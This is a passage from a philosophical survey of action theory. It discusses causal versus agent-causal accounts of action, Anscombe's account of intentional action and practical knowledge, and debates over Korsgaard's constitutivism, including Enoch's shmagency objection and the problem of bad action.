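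Richard Taylor, Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor concluded that agents themselves are causes, and that their causing things doesn't reduce to causation by their mental states. Taylor argued that he is never identical with any event or state, so if he really causes something, no event or state can be its real cause. This again assumes that the two kinds of cause exclude each other. Hu uses Randolph Clarke's distinction between an ordinary and a fundamental sense in which agents cause things. Causal theorists can accept that agents cause things in the ordinary sense, which is to bring them about by exercising their capacities. They deny that agents cause things in the fundamental sense, which requires that an agent's causing something not consist in anything more basic.

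Hu argues that our experience of acting is compatible with the causal theory, even though it may seem to support the fundamental sense. When you raise your hand, you feel that you are raising it, and you don't feel a wish causing it to rise. Hu's reason, which draws on Terence Horgan and Clarke, is that failing to experience your mental states as causes is different from experiencing that they are not causes. Similarly, heat consists in the movement of molecules, though it doesn't feel like moving molecules. Hu's conclusion seems right, but it gives no positive reason to accept the theory.

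A standard objection to agent causation, due to C. D. Broad, is that it doesn't explain why an action happens when it does. Suppose a woman raises her arm at noon to hail a taxi. She existed all morning, so if she is the cause, why did her arm rise at noon and not at ten? The natural answer is that she saw a taxi at noon. But then her seeing it seems to be at least part of the cause, which gives the causal theorist a starting point. A defender of agent causation can reply that agents have a basic power to choose when to act. She may have this power, but saying so doesn't explain how she exercises it.

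### The whole human being

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, accepts the strong reading but does not accept that people cause their own actions. She holds that an action is an event of someone's doing something, so identifying an action already involves identifying its agent. A driver causes the effects of her action, such as the car's stopping when she slams on the brakes. Hornsby argues that causal theorists leave the driver out because they start with states and movements and try to construct her action from them. Adding another mental state, as Velleman and Bratman do, does not change this starting point.

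Hornsby argues from cases in which people do things without moving. Someone who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed does so intentionally and for a reason, but her letting it ring isn't a bodily movement. Similarly, a woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil the producer's show by slipping a sleeping tablet into the star's drink or by not turning up. In either case, we explain what she did by saying that she wanted revenge. Hornsby infers that when we give such explanations, we describe the person and don't claim that one item inside her caused another.

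This is a serious problem for a theory that defines every intentional action as a bodily movement with certain causes. But a causal theorist could broaden the theory. Whether the woman turned up depended on what she wanted, and that looks like a causal fact even if her absence was not an event. So the argument counts against one form of the causal theory more clearly than it shows that causal accounts leave the agent out.

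Hornsby's own account is that someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, so that her arm rises because she tries. If a neuroscientist intervenes between her trying and the movement, he pre-empts her capacity, so she doesn't raise her arm. Hornsby admits that this account is circular, because it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise one. The usual objection to circular accounts is that they can be true without telling us what we wanted to know. Shepherd also appeals to an agent's abilities, but he tries to explain these in terms of how often her behaviour would match her plans. Hornsby would have to show that any such attempt must fail. It isn't enough to show that a description of nerve signals leaves out the person whose nerves they are.

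Helen Steward applies a similar idea to animals in general. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that a whole animal settles how its body will move, and that nothing settles this before it acts. She concludes that nobody could act at all if the past and the laws of nature determined everything that happens. Critics find it implausible that a discovery in physics could show that no one has ever acted. They also doubt that a whole animal can make a difference beyond that made by its parts and their arrangement. Steward replies that the organisation of the whole affects what the parts do, but a causal theorist can agree that organisation matters.

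McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, tries to keep the whole agent within a causal theory. He agrees with Hornsby that Velleman and Bratman add to the theory in the wrong place, because a person who deliberates must already be able to move herself, as bears and giraffes can. He compares an animal to a football team. When a quarterback throws the ball and a receiver carries it into the end zone, the team scores, because the rules give the players their roles on the team. McAdam thinks desires have a similar role in an animal, which is to track what is good for it and move it to pursue that good, and that this is why the movements they cause are the animal's own.

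The stomach also works for the good of the whole animal, but digesting isn't an action. McAdam can reply that the function of desire is to guide choice and action. That distinguishes desire from the stomach, but it uses action to explain desire, when the causal theory was supposed to explain action. His proposal also makes the theory partly normative, since a part with a function can perform it well or badly.

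Some causal theorists would say that asking how movements with the right mental causes could amount to someone's acting is like asking why water is H2O, and that no further explanation is needed. McAdam replies that we can still ask whether the causal theory fits what we already believe about action, such as that people who act intentionally control what they do, cause things to happen, and know what they are doing. The disappearing-agent problem does not show that a causal theory of action as such must fail this test. Causal theorists have made the most progress on control, and have said less about why people usually know what they are doing without watching themselves do it.

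## Is an action intentional because the agent can say why she is doing it?

If someone asks why you are standing on a chair, you know without looking that you are, and you can probably say why. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, built her account of intentional action around this fact. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies.

The relevant sense of "Why?" has to be specified, since people also ask why the stove is smoking. Anscombe saw a danger of circularity in saying that the question asks for the agent's reason for acting, because we might then have to explain a reason for acting as whatever answers the question. She also thought she could not simply set aside involuntary movements at the start, since the difference between voluntary and involuntary was part of what puzzled her. So she tried to identify the relevant sense by looking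 at the answers people give.

### Which answers accept the question?

Suppose a passenger is humming on a bus and someone asks her why. If she says, "I was not aware I was doing that," she refuses the question, and she was not humming intentionally. Being unaware doesn't always clear a person of blame. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a guide for students, points out that when we hold people responsible we also ask whether they should have known what they were doing.

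The agent also refuses the question if her answer gives only evidence or a cause. If your leg jerks as you fall asleep, you know without looking that it jerked, but you would have to investigate to learn why. The case is harder if you knock a cup off the table because something startled you, since you can say why without investigating. Anscombe calls what startled you a mental cause and distinguishes it from a reason for acting, though she admits that the line is not always sharp, as when someone says, "I put it down because he told me to."

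The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* lists the answers an agent can give that show she accepts the question "Why?". Some mention a future aim ("To end the war"), and others interpret the action ("Out of curiosity"). An answer can also mention something in the past, if it gives grounds for doing good or harm to someone ("They attacked us first").

An agent who answers "For no particular reason" also accepts the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket. Idle doodling is therefore intentional on her account, so intentional action is less closely tied to reasons than it first appears.

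The answer "For no particular reason" doesn't always make sense. As McGinn notes in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, Wittgenstein imagined getting up, leaving the house, coming straight back in and saying, "I just did." We would find this strange and have trouble understanding someone who often behaved this way. Anscombe adds that if "For no particular reason" were the only answer anyone gave, there would be no question "Why?" and no intentional action. People can doodle on purpose for no particular reason only because they do many other things for reasons.

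### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison, and the man knows it. Four descriptions of what he is doing are true:

A. He is moving his arm up and down.  
B. He is operating the pump.  
C. He is refilling the house's water supply.  
D. He is poisoning the people who live there.

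If we ask him why he is moving his arm, he says that he is operating the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he says that he is refilling the water supply, and if we ask again, that he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer gives the intention with which he does what the earlier descriptions report, so he could also have answered the first question by saying that he is poisoning the inhabitants. If we ask why he is poisoning them, he may give a further aim, such as bringing about world peace. It would be odd to add "He is bringing about world peace" as a fifth description, since so far he has only pumped some water.

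The man may also be clicking out a steady rhythm and casting a shadow on the rock behind him. If he says he hadn't noticed the shadow, he is not casting it intentionally, and it has no place in the series of means and ends. For Anscombe, his pumping is intentional because it belongs to that series, not because the movement has some extra feature at the time. So she would not answer Wittgenstein's question about raising an arm by looking for a mental ingredient.

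Now suppose another man works the pump. He also knows about the poison, but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On Anscombe's account, he pumps intentionally, but his answer doesn't show that he poisons anyone intentionally, even if we blame him just as much.

He might be lying. According to Anscombe, someone can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't bring about the second. To help check his answer, we could tell both men that the poison has lost its strength. The poisoner would no longer have any point in pumping, while the employee could carry on as before.

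A causal theorist will ask what this difference consists in, since both men know about the poison and both might hate the people in the house. Davidson argued that a person can have a reason without acting on it. He would say that both men may wish to kill, but that the wish causes only one of them to pump. Anscombe needs another answer, and she would most naturally look for it in what each man understands himself to be doing.

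### Knowing without looking

She calls this understanding practical knowledge. It is one kind of knowledge without observation, as is your knowledge of where your limbs are. You have to look to know what someone else is writing on a board, but not to know what you are writing yourself.

Ozaltun (2016) defends Anscombe's claim that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. A weaker view is that you have practical knowledge only of your intention, and learn what your hand is doing by looking. Anscombe's bolder claim makes her view interesting, since few philosophers would be surprised that people know what they intend.

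Anscombe borrows Thomas Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Aristotle distinguished a thing's efficient cause, which brings it about, from its formal cause, which makes it the kind of thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that practical knowledge is a formal cause because the agent's grasp of what she is doing determines which intentional action it is. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought it was an efficient cause, which would make her view closer to Davidson's than it looks.

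A formal cause also sets a standard. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. The agent's understanding of her action is like the shopper's list, so when it doesn't match what happens, the error may be in her performance.

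So Anscombe does think intentional action involves a norm, but a modest one, set by the agent's own purpose. The poisoner satisfies it if he pumps efficiently, even if he lacks good principles and owes no one an explanation.

She also imagines a man who directs a building project only by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports on it. If all goes well, he knows what his workers are doing because he told them to do it. If they ignore him, he doesn't know. But even when they obey, one might think he is only guessing correctly unless he has grounds for trusting them.

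Sarah Paul explains how people know what they are doing in a way that suits causal theorists. She thinks that people know what they intend and infer from this what they are doing, since they usually carry out their intentions. The inference is so quick and automatic that it doesn't feel like one. Critics object that this makes a person's knowledge of her own actions too much like an observer's. They are right about what the account gives up, but this doesn't show that it is false.

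### Explaining an action by a larger one

Michael Thompson, who developed Anscombe's ideas in work from 2008, takes the answers at the pump at face value. When the man says, "I am moving my arm because I am pumping water," he explains one action by a larger one that is under way and includes it, without mentioning a desire or an intention. Thompson thinks this is the most basic way to give a reason for an action.

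Such explanations depend on the action being in progress. If the man said, "I have moved the lever because I have poisoned the inhabitants," he would sound as though he had promised to move it once they were dead. This is easy to miss with Davidson's favourite examples, such as flicking a switch, because the actions are over so quickly.

During a longer action such as making an omelette, a woman may go to the shop for milk. While she queues, she is making an omelette in a broad sense, and she buys the milk because she is making one. But she might drop the eggs on the way to the pan, in which case she was making an omelette even though she never finished it.

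John Hyman holds that a fact can be your reason for doing something only if you know it, which offers a way to argue from such explanations to practical knowledge. If the woman's reason for buying milk is that she is making an omelette, she must know that she is making one. If every intentional action can serve as a reason for some smaller action in this way, agents must know what they are doing whenever they act intentionally.

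A causal theorist can ask what makes it true that the woman queuing to buy milk is making an omelette. Presumably it is true because she intends to make one, since otherwise she would only be buying milk. Her intention might then explain both the purchase and the larger action. Thompson replies that intending, preparing and doing are all phases of one activity, with no important boundary between them. This is plausible once she has set off for the shop, but it seems strained for the man who intends to build a squirrel house and never picks up a hammer.

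### Ten carbon copies

If practical knowledge makes an action intentional, nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls this requirement the knowledge thesis. The case of the passenger on the bus seems to support it, but Schwenkler points out that "I didn't realise I was humming" expresses a complete lack of awareness. The case therefore shows at most that an agent must have some awareness of what she is doing intentionally, and awareness can fall short of knowledge.

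According to Kneer, almost all philosophers reject the thesis, mainly because of an example of Davidson's. A man presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He can't tell whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he isn't confident that it is. Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

Anscombe's defenders reply that what the man knows depends on whether he can try again. Normally, if he finds that he has made only five copies, he can make five more. He can therefore know that he is making ten copies, even if he doesn't know that this attempt will produce all ten, just as the woman in the queue can know that she is making an omelette. But if he is in a copying tournament and has only one try, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. They say that if he then succeeds by pressing as hard as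 he can, his success is too accidental to be intentional.

The first half of this reply is convincing. The second half is less convincing, because success can be uncertain without being accidental. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't win intentionally, but a good basketball player who makes about half of her long shots seems to score intentionally when one goes in, even though she doesn't know that she is scoring as the ball leaves her hands.

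Schwenkler also describes a case that avoids the worry about accidents. A man is filling one of several cisterns in order to poison the people in a house. He knows that some are broken but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He is in full control of what he is doing and can say why he is filling the cistern, but he can honestly claim only that he *thinks* he is filling it. So the question "Why?" applies to an action he doesn't know he is performing.

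Juan Piñeros Glasscock raises a more general problem. A cyclist who is deliberately keeping above a certain speed might tire so gradually that she can't feel each small change. Just before she drops below that speed, she is still intentionally keeping above it and believes that she is. A moment later she would still believe this, but she would be wrong. If you know something only when you could not easily have been wrong, then just before the drop she doesn't know that she is keeping above that speed.

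Davidson thought that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description. The man with the carbon paper may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is writing. Other philosophers hold only that an agent who is doing something intentionally must believe she is doing it, or that she normally knows she is.

These weaker claims are easier to defend, but they give up much of what was distinctive in Anscombe's view. If people normally, but not always, know what they are doing, knowledge can't be what makes every intentional action intentional. A causal theorist can also agree that an agent need only represent herself as filling the cistern, since he thinks intentions represent actions. He would still disagree with Anscombe, who thought this representation was part of what the action is and not a separate cause of the movement.

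### Self-knowledge or a shared practice?

There are two ways to understand the role of the question "Why?". On one reading, the question is a way to find out what the agent already knows about herself. *Intention* is then mainly a book about self-knowledge, and *What am I and What am I doing?* treats practical knowledge as a kind of self-knowledge. A man who loses the ability to speak halfway through pumping is no problem for this reading, because he still knows what he is doing and why.

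The other reading starts from the practice of asking for and giving reasons. Frey (2023) describes Anscombe's project as anchoring intention in this practice, and notes that we can typically observe one another's intentions and ask when we are unsure. Rachael Wiseman, whose guide to *Intention* McGinn discusses, thinks Anscombe was describing the order in how we ordinarily talk about what people do, not offering a theory of mental states. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism Reframed*, draws on a similar reading to support a relational account of agency.

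The practice reading doesn't imply that nobody could act without other people. The question "Why?" can apply to what a man does at a pump even if nobody is there to ask it. People may also need a shared practice to have the concept of an intentional action, but not to act intentionally. Similarly, people needed a shared language to classify whales as mammals, but whales were mammals before then. Anscombe herself discusses intention in animals, and a cat can stalk a bird without ever having given anyone a reason.

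Some actions do require a practice or another person. Wittgenstein held that nobody could intend to play chess if the technique of the game didn't exist, and nobody can hire someone without a person to hire. But pumping water requires neither. And even with chess, the last person alive who knew the rules could presumably play against herself, so her dependence on the people who taught her would be only causal.

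To show that agency itself requires other people, a defender of the practice reading must argue that no one could get her own intentions right or wrong without a standard shared with others. McGinn finds some support for this in Wittgenstein, who thought that an established practice shows what counts as following a rule correctly. The defender must also explain why it isn't enough to have learned that standard from others in the past.

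## Is self-government part of what agency is?

For Anscombe, the poisoner at the pump falls short only if what he does fails to match his own purpose. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that anyone who acts is also subject to principles of self-government, whatever their purposes. On her view, following these principles is what makes someone an agent, so people don't become agents first and then decide whether to follow them. She thinks moral principles are among them.

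### Korsgaard's argument

A hungry dog that finds a sausage will usually just eat it. A hungry woman can notice that she wants the sausage and ask herself whether to eat it. Korsgaard starts from this capacity for reflection, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who can reflect is aware of the desires that prompt her to act, so she has to choose whether to act on them.
2. To choose, she needs a principle about what counts as a reason for doing what.
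3. A movement is her action only if she brings it about herself, as opposed to some force at work in her.
4. If her principle covered only this desire on this occasion, nothing would distinguish her from the desire.
5. So she must choose her principle as a law that also covers other cases, which is what the categorical imperative requires.
6. In acting, she also makes herself the cause of some end, so she must take the means to it, which is what the hypothetical imperative requires.
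7. Following these two imperatives therefore unifies her as an agent, and they bind anyone who acts.
8. The law in step 5 must be one that every rational being could share, so morality binds anyone who acts.

Both imperatives come from Immanuel Kant. The hypothetical imperative requires you to take the necessary means to your ends. The categorical imperative requires you to act only on principles that you could will as universal laws.

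The fourth step is the least familiar. Suppose a woman goes home early because she is tired. If her principle is to stop when she is too tired to work well, she can use it again tomorrow to judge whether her tiredness is a good enough reason to stop. But suppose she wills only to go home because of this tiredness, with no implications for any other occasion. Tomorrow she stays late because of a burst of ambition, and that has no wider implications either. Korsgaard thinks that there would then be one impulse followed by another, and no person distinct from them who chose to act on either.

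The woman's principle can allow exceptions. She may stay late when she is tired but has a deadline, as long as she treats the deadline as a reason and would treat similar deadlines the same way.

One might object that the woman has the same body and memories on both days, and Bratman would add that her plans and policies connect them. Korsgaard can answer that people disown some of their bodies' impulses, so having the same body doesn't settle which movements are the woman's own. But Korsgaard's argument seems to show only that someone who *never* acted on a general principle would not be an agent. A person who usually acts on principles might still do something just this once, like Anscombe's idle doodler.

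### How acting could make an agent

Korsgaard explains the unity of an agent through Plato's comparison between a soul and a city. A city goes to war only when its officials decide to in the way its constitution lays down, not when some citizens raid a neighbouring city on their own initiative. Similarly, a person acts when her movement comes from her own constitution, and so from her as a whole. She gives herself this constitution by deliberating and choosing, which is why Korsgaard says that action constitutes the agent.

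This sounds paradoxical, because it seems that someone must already exist to constitute herself. Korsgaard replies that living things do this all the time. A giraffe keeps itself in existence as a giraffe by eating leaves and doing the other things that giraffes do, and it was never a complete giraffe before it began doing them. The comparison helps explain how an agent maintains herself by acting, but it is less helpful in explaining how a child who is not yet an agent becomes one.

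Korsgaard also compares an agent to a house. A house is meant to shelter people, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house by the same standard that makes it a house. Berdini describes this as the double nature of constitutive norms, which define both what something is and how it ought to be. Korsgaard needs both, since a principle that described every agent perfectly could never be violated. If the categorical imperative is constitutive of action, it is hard to explain how anyone acts wrongly. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) tries to solve this problem.

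### From unity to morality

The last step is the most disputed. Korsgaard describes a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop to look at a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets a friend and goes off for a beer. Jeremy is badly disunified, but Korsgaard accepts that "I shall do whatever I feel like doing" is a universal principle, because it applies whenever he feels like doing something. So merely requiring an agent to have a universal principle excludes very little.

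A person can also be well unified and bad. G. A. Cohen imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He keeps to the code when he is afraid and despises himself if he breaks it. His code is a law that covers many cases and sets him apart from his passing desires, but he doesn't think it protects his victims.

In her earlier work, Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso needs some reason to care about his code, and that he can have one only if he values himself as a human being, which commits him to valuing other human beings too. In *Self-Constitution* she relies more on the idea that reasons are public. When you decide today to see the dentist tomorrow, you expect your reason to still count for you tomorrow, even if you are frightened by then. To carry out any plan, you must be able to share reasons with your later self, and Korsgaard thinks that sharing reasons with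 other people is the same kind of thing.

Korsgaard thinks that you and your later self form one agent only because you share reasons. She therefore can't accept, as it stands, the obvious reply that your later self is you and a stranger is not. Her point is a good answer to someone who takes the unity of a person for granted, but it doesn't help with the Mafioso. He can share reasons with his later self, and even with the rest of his gang, while refusing to share any with the shopkeeper he robs.

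*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* challenges the argument using another of Korsgaard's examples, Harriet, who lets her friend Emma run her life. Korsgaard holds that autonomy is constitutive of action, so that anyone who acts is trying to act autonomously. The paper argues that two of her main arguments for this claim do not show that Harriet would be acting wrongly. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011) agrees that only an account like hers can explain the categorical force of morality, but treats which moral theory follows from such an account as a separate question.

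### Aims that every action has

Velleman and Paul Katsafanas avoid this step by starting from an aim instead of a law. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas explains that action has a constitutive aim if every action has that aim, and having it is part of what makes something an action. If you aim at something, then achieving it is a standard of success for what you are doing. Their shared argument is roughly:

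1. Every action aims at G.
2. Anyone who aims at G has some reason to achieve it.
3. So every agent has some reason to achieve G.

For Velleman, G is self-understanding. He accepts that a person's reasons depend on what could motivate her, which seems to make them vary from person to person. But if a motive is part of being an agent, every agent has it, and the reasons that depend on it apply to everyone.

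The aim is universal, but the actions that serve it can vary from person to person. A man who thinks of himself as a loyal friend can make better sense of helping a friend to move house than of refusing without an excuse, while a proud recluse might make better sense of refusing. Velleman thinks that people understand themselves partly by making themselves understandable to one another, and that this pushes them towards shared ways of life that have something in common with morality. He doesn't claim that anyone would lose her agency by committing a single immoral act.

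Katsafanas proposes two constitutive aims. One is that you approve of your action and would still approve of it if you knew more about where your motives came from. Velleman's man who quarrelled with his friend fails by this standard if he would be dismayed to learn that resentment had sharpened his replies. The other aim, which Katsafanas takes from Friedrich Nietzsche, is to meet and overcome resistance. A mountaineer wants to reach the summit, but she would feel cheated if a helicopter took her there. Katsafanas thinks all reflective action has this aim because of the drives that motivate it. If he is right, everyone has some reason to seek challenges and to revise values that condemn doing so. This is only one reason among others, and it leaves much of ordinary morality unsettled.

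The aim of overcoming resistance fits mountaineering better than it fits buying stamps, since most people would rather not queue for stamps. Katsafanas can reply that people buy stamps as part of some larger, more demanding project, but this is hard to believe of every errand. In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) examines Korsgaard's, Velleman's and Katsafanas's accounts of agency and concludes that they all rest on implausible assumptions about agency.

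### The shmagent

David Enoch argued in 2006 that even if one of these accounts of agency is correct, it cannot explain why anyone has reason to do anything. Enoch (2011), in *New Waves in Metaethics*, defends this objection against several replies. He asks us to imagine a shmagent, a creature that lacks whatever is constitutive of agency but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible.

Korsgaard might warn the shmagent that unless she follows the categorical imperative, she won't count as an agent and her movements won't count as actions. The shmagent can answer, "So what?", because she is happy to be a shmagent and perform shmactions. Similarly, someone who enjoys arranging chess pieces in attractive patterns has no reason to mind if you tell him he moved his king illegally.

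It would make no difference if he really were playing chess. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates Enoch's point with a player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct move in chess, but she should get out of the building. Enoch adds that anyone in the early stages of a chess game is also playing countless games that nobody has heard of. In one of them, a player wins only by checkmating the opponent in an even number of moves. Meeting the conditions for playing this game doesn't give the player a reason to try to win it.

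Enoch concludes that an activity's norms give you reasons only if you have a reason to take part in it. If agency is like this, its norms give you reasons only if you have a reason to be an agent. A constitutivist who can't supply that reason hasn't shown that the norms of agency matter any more than the rules of the invented game. If she finds it elsewhere, then at least one reason, the most basic one, doesn't come from the nature of agency.

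Velleman has an answer to the shmagent that Korsgaard may not have. He thinks wanting to understand oneself is part of being an agent, so anyone who asks why she should care about self-understanding already cares about it. Enoch replies that this doesn't answer her question. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who is moved by the national anthem and by his country's tennis results. He thinks he shouldn't care about such things and has tried unsuccessfully to stop. Someone who points out that he does care is right, but hasn't answered his question of whether he should.

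This is a serious problem for the second premise of the argument from constitutive aims. Caring about something doesn't always give you a reason to pursue it, and being unable to stop caring doesn't seem to change that. But the patriot can criticise his patriotism because he has other convictions to judge it by. If every action has the same aim, a constitutivist may doubt that anyone has a position from which to criticise that aim.

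### Can anyone stand outside agency?

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has the largest jurisdiction. Playing chess, running a business and building a house are all exercises of agency, and so is switching from one to another. Second, agency is closed under reflection. You can stop playing chess while you consider whether to play, but you can't suspend your agency while you consider whether to be an agent, because considering it is itself an exercise of agency.

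On this view, a shmagent who argues with Korsgaard is already giving and asking for reasons, so she isn't indifferent to agency. A creature that really was indifferent might make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks they would be no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting the same speech.

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that someone who can't leave the game of agency could still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero answers that a person can play chess this way because she can go through the motions with some other aim in mind. But he argues that anyone who pretends to be an agent is acting intentionally, and is therefore an agent.

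Enoch replies that constitutivists have mistaken a philosophical problem for an opponent in a debate. He imagines a philosopher who believes that papers make philosophy superficial and defends this view in a paper. Having written one may embarrass her, but her arguments could still be sound, and other philosophers would still have to answer them. Similarly, even if no shmagent could raise the question without undermining herself, the rest of us would still want to know why the norms of agency have authority over us.

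Enoch is right that inescapability doesn't amount to authority. A person falling from a great height can't stop falling, but that gives her no reason to fall. Still, Ferrero has weakened the comparison with chess. We can ask whether there is a reason to play chess because we can judge it by standards other than its own. If we have no such standards for agency, what is true of chess may not be true of agency. Ferrero admits that this does not guarantee that agents who ask whether they have reason to be agents will find that they do. He also leaves open whether substantive norms can be derived from agency.

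### Reasons for someone who cannot act

Silverstein defends constitutivism but thinks the appeal to inescapability is a mistake, because people escape agency every night by falling asleep. You can't leave agency on purpose without first doing something on purpose, but you also can't leave your office without first doing something in it, and that doesn't make your office inescapable.

Silverstein distinguishes two questions someone might mean when she asks why she should be an agent. One is whether to go on being an agent, which people ask when, for example, they wonder whether to take a nap or have a general anaesthetic. The norms of agency can favour stopping for a while, and Silverstein thinks they keep their authority over an agent when they do. If pleasure were the aim of all action and falling asleep were the most pleasant option, that would be a reason to do it precisely because pleasure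 was the aim.

The other question is whether someone who is *not* an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein argues that this question makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. A sleeping man, for example, can't wake up for a reason, though something may wake him. Saying that a shmagent has reasons for "shmaction" instead only invents a word, just as we could invent "ractions" for rocks to perform and then ask about their reasons for raction.

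In his 2011 chapter, Enoch had already responded to a similar distinction that Velleman drew. According to Silverstein, Enoch thinks we can understand the question "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" without first saying whether the person asking it is an agent. Silverstein replies that it seems intelligible only because we hear it as an agent's question.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies more simply that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no further reason to be one. For example, a woman who had no good reason to become a mother has strong reasons to feed her child once she is one. Enoch could point out that her reasons come from the child's needs and not just from what it is to be a mother. But the example does show that you can have reasons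 because of what you are without having had a reason to become it.

I think these replies answer the demand for a reason to be an agent, but they leave open a narrower question that an ordinary agent can ask. Suppose Velleman convinces a woman that all her actions aim at self-understanding. She also wants to be kind, and sometimes she would understand herself better if she stayed as selfish as she has always been. She can ask why self-understanding should have any special authority over her without asking whether to stop being an agent. Silverstein answers that being a reason for action just is being suitably related to the constitutive aim. If so, she is asking why reasons should count as reasons. Silverstein's claim would settle the matter if it were true, but a constitutivist needs to argue for it, since it doesn't follow from the fact that all actions have the aim.

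### Constitutive norms without morality

Someone can believe that agency has constitutive norms without believing that those norms ground morality. Enoch mainly objects to the claim about morality, or more generally to the claim that constitutive norms explain why we have the reasons we do. He grants for the sake of argument that agency has a constitutive aim. His shmagent grants this too, agrees that she isn't an agent, and asks why she should mind. Her question is therefore no reason to reject Korsgaard's account of what agency is.

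She does raise another problem for that account, since one may wonder why she isn't an agent if she can deliberate, make plans and argue with philosophers. Ferrero suggests that such a shmagent is really proposing a different account of agency, on which agency doesn't require self-constitution. Enoch raises a similar doubt with the example of playing chess with his daughter. He follows the rules but doesn't care who wins, and may even let her win, yet most people would say he is playing chess. Similarly, someone who doesn't care about understanding herself still seems able to act.

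Enoch also points out that constitutivists face a trade-off. The more they include in the nature of agency, the more norms they can derive from it, but the harder it is to believe that every agent meets the description. The hypothetical imperative requires only a modest account of agency. Suppose a man intends to catch a train and knows that he must leave now, but he stays in his chair without changing his mind. He fails by a standard that his own intention sets. If he never took the means to any of his supposed ends, we would doubt that he had any ends. So agents are plausibly subject to this norm because they are agents, but the poisoner at the pump satisfies it as well as anyone.

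Leffler tries to derive morality from this modest starting point differently. He describes agents in terms of their beliefs and desires, adds a norm of instrumental rationality, and holds that a person's reasons depend on what an idealised version of her would desire. He then argues that everyone has reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents in satisfying their desires. His account assumes less about agency than Korsgaard's, but the argument now depends mainly on the idealisation. He would also need a further argument to show that we have moral reasons to care for those who can't cooperate, such as infants.

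Berdini prefers to separate Korsgaard's account of agency from her ambition to explain why norms have authority, and doubts that the norms of agency are the same as moral norms. Berdini (2019) argues in *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* that the norms of agency include social norms that are not norms of practical reasoning. If so, Korsgaard would be right that agency has constitutive norms but wrong about which ones.

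Korsgaard holds that other animals can act without reflecting, and that their instincts do for them what principles do for people. Her claim about self-government is therefore about creatures that can step back from their desires, and a limited version of it is plausible for them. A woman who decides to write a novel has to treat this decision as settling what she does on mornings when she would rather stay in bed. If she never treated a decision as settling what she would do later, she couldn't write a novel, though she could still reach for a glass of water.

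## Does agency come in degrees?

Korsgaard's claim that the categorical imperative is part of what makes something an action raises the problem of bad action. If she is right, it seems that a shopkeeper who cheats a customer is not acting at all, so he is not acting badly and nobody can blame him.

If meeting a standard is what makes something an action, then whatever misses the standard seems not to be an action. Peter Railton compares this to a laboratory test. A chemist who finds that the metal in her tray has atomic number 82 has discovered that it isn't gold, rather than that it is defective gold. A solution to this problem must allow a norm to apply to something that doesn't satisfy it, a requirement that Lindeman (2017) calls Violability in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*.

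Korsgaard responds that becoming a unified agent "admits of degrees". A house with a leaking roof is still a house, and similarly the shopkeeper has unified himself badly but well enough to act. She adds that a person can govern himself by the wrong law. Following Plato's *Republic*, she describes people ruled by honour, by prudence, by whatever they happen to want, or by a single obsession. Each has a constitution of a kind, as a badly governed city does.

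### Is a wrongdoer less of an agent?

On Korsgaard's account, unity makes a person an agent and doing wrong makes her less unified, so the worse she behaves, the less of an agent she is. This is awkward because, if responsibility also depends on how much of an agent someone is, the worst people would be the least responsible, and a murderer's wickedness would partly excuse the murder.

Korsgaard could say that a person is fully responsible for an action as long as she is unified enough for it to be hers, just as a bad novelist is as much the author of her novel as a good one is. This avoids the consequence, but only because responsibility no longer varies with unity.

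Pauer-Studer doubts that wrongdoers are disunified, since people often reflect carefully on how to achieve bad ends. Cohen's Mafioso, for example, seems better unified than most honest people. Pauer-Studer also thinks the appeal to Plato undermines Korsgaard's case for morality. To ground morality, Korsgaard argues that the law of an autonomous will is the categorical imperative, but to explain bad action she says that such a will can adopt some other law.

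Korsgaard's distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law might help. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the categorical imperative requires only that you act on some universal law, while the moral law requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. The Mafioso might obey the categorical imperative, and so be a complete agent, while breaking the moral law. But then morality isn't part of what makes him an agent, and Korsgaard has to rely on her disputed argument that reasons are public.

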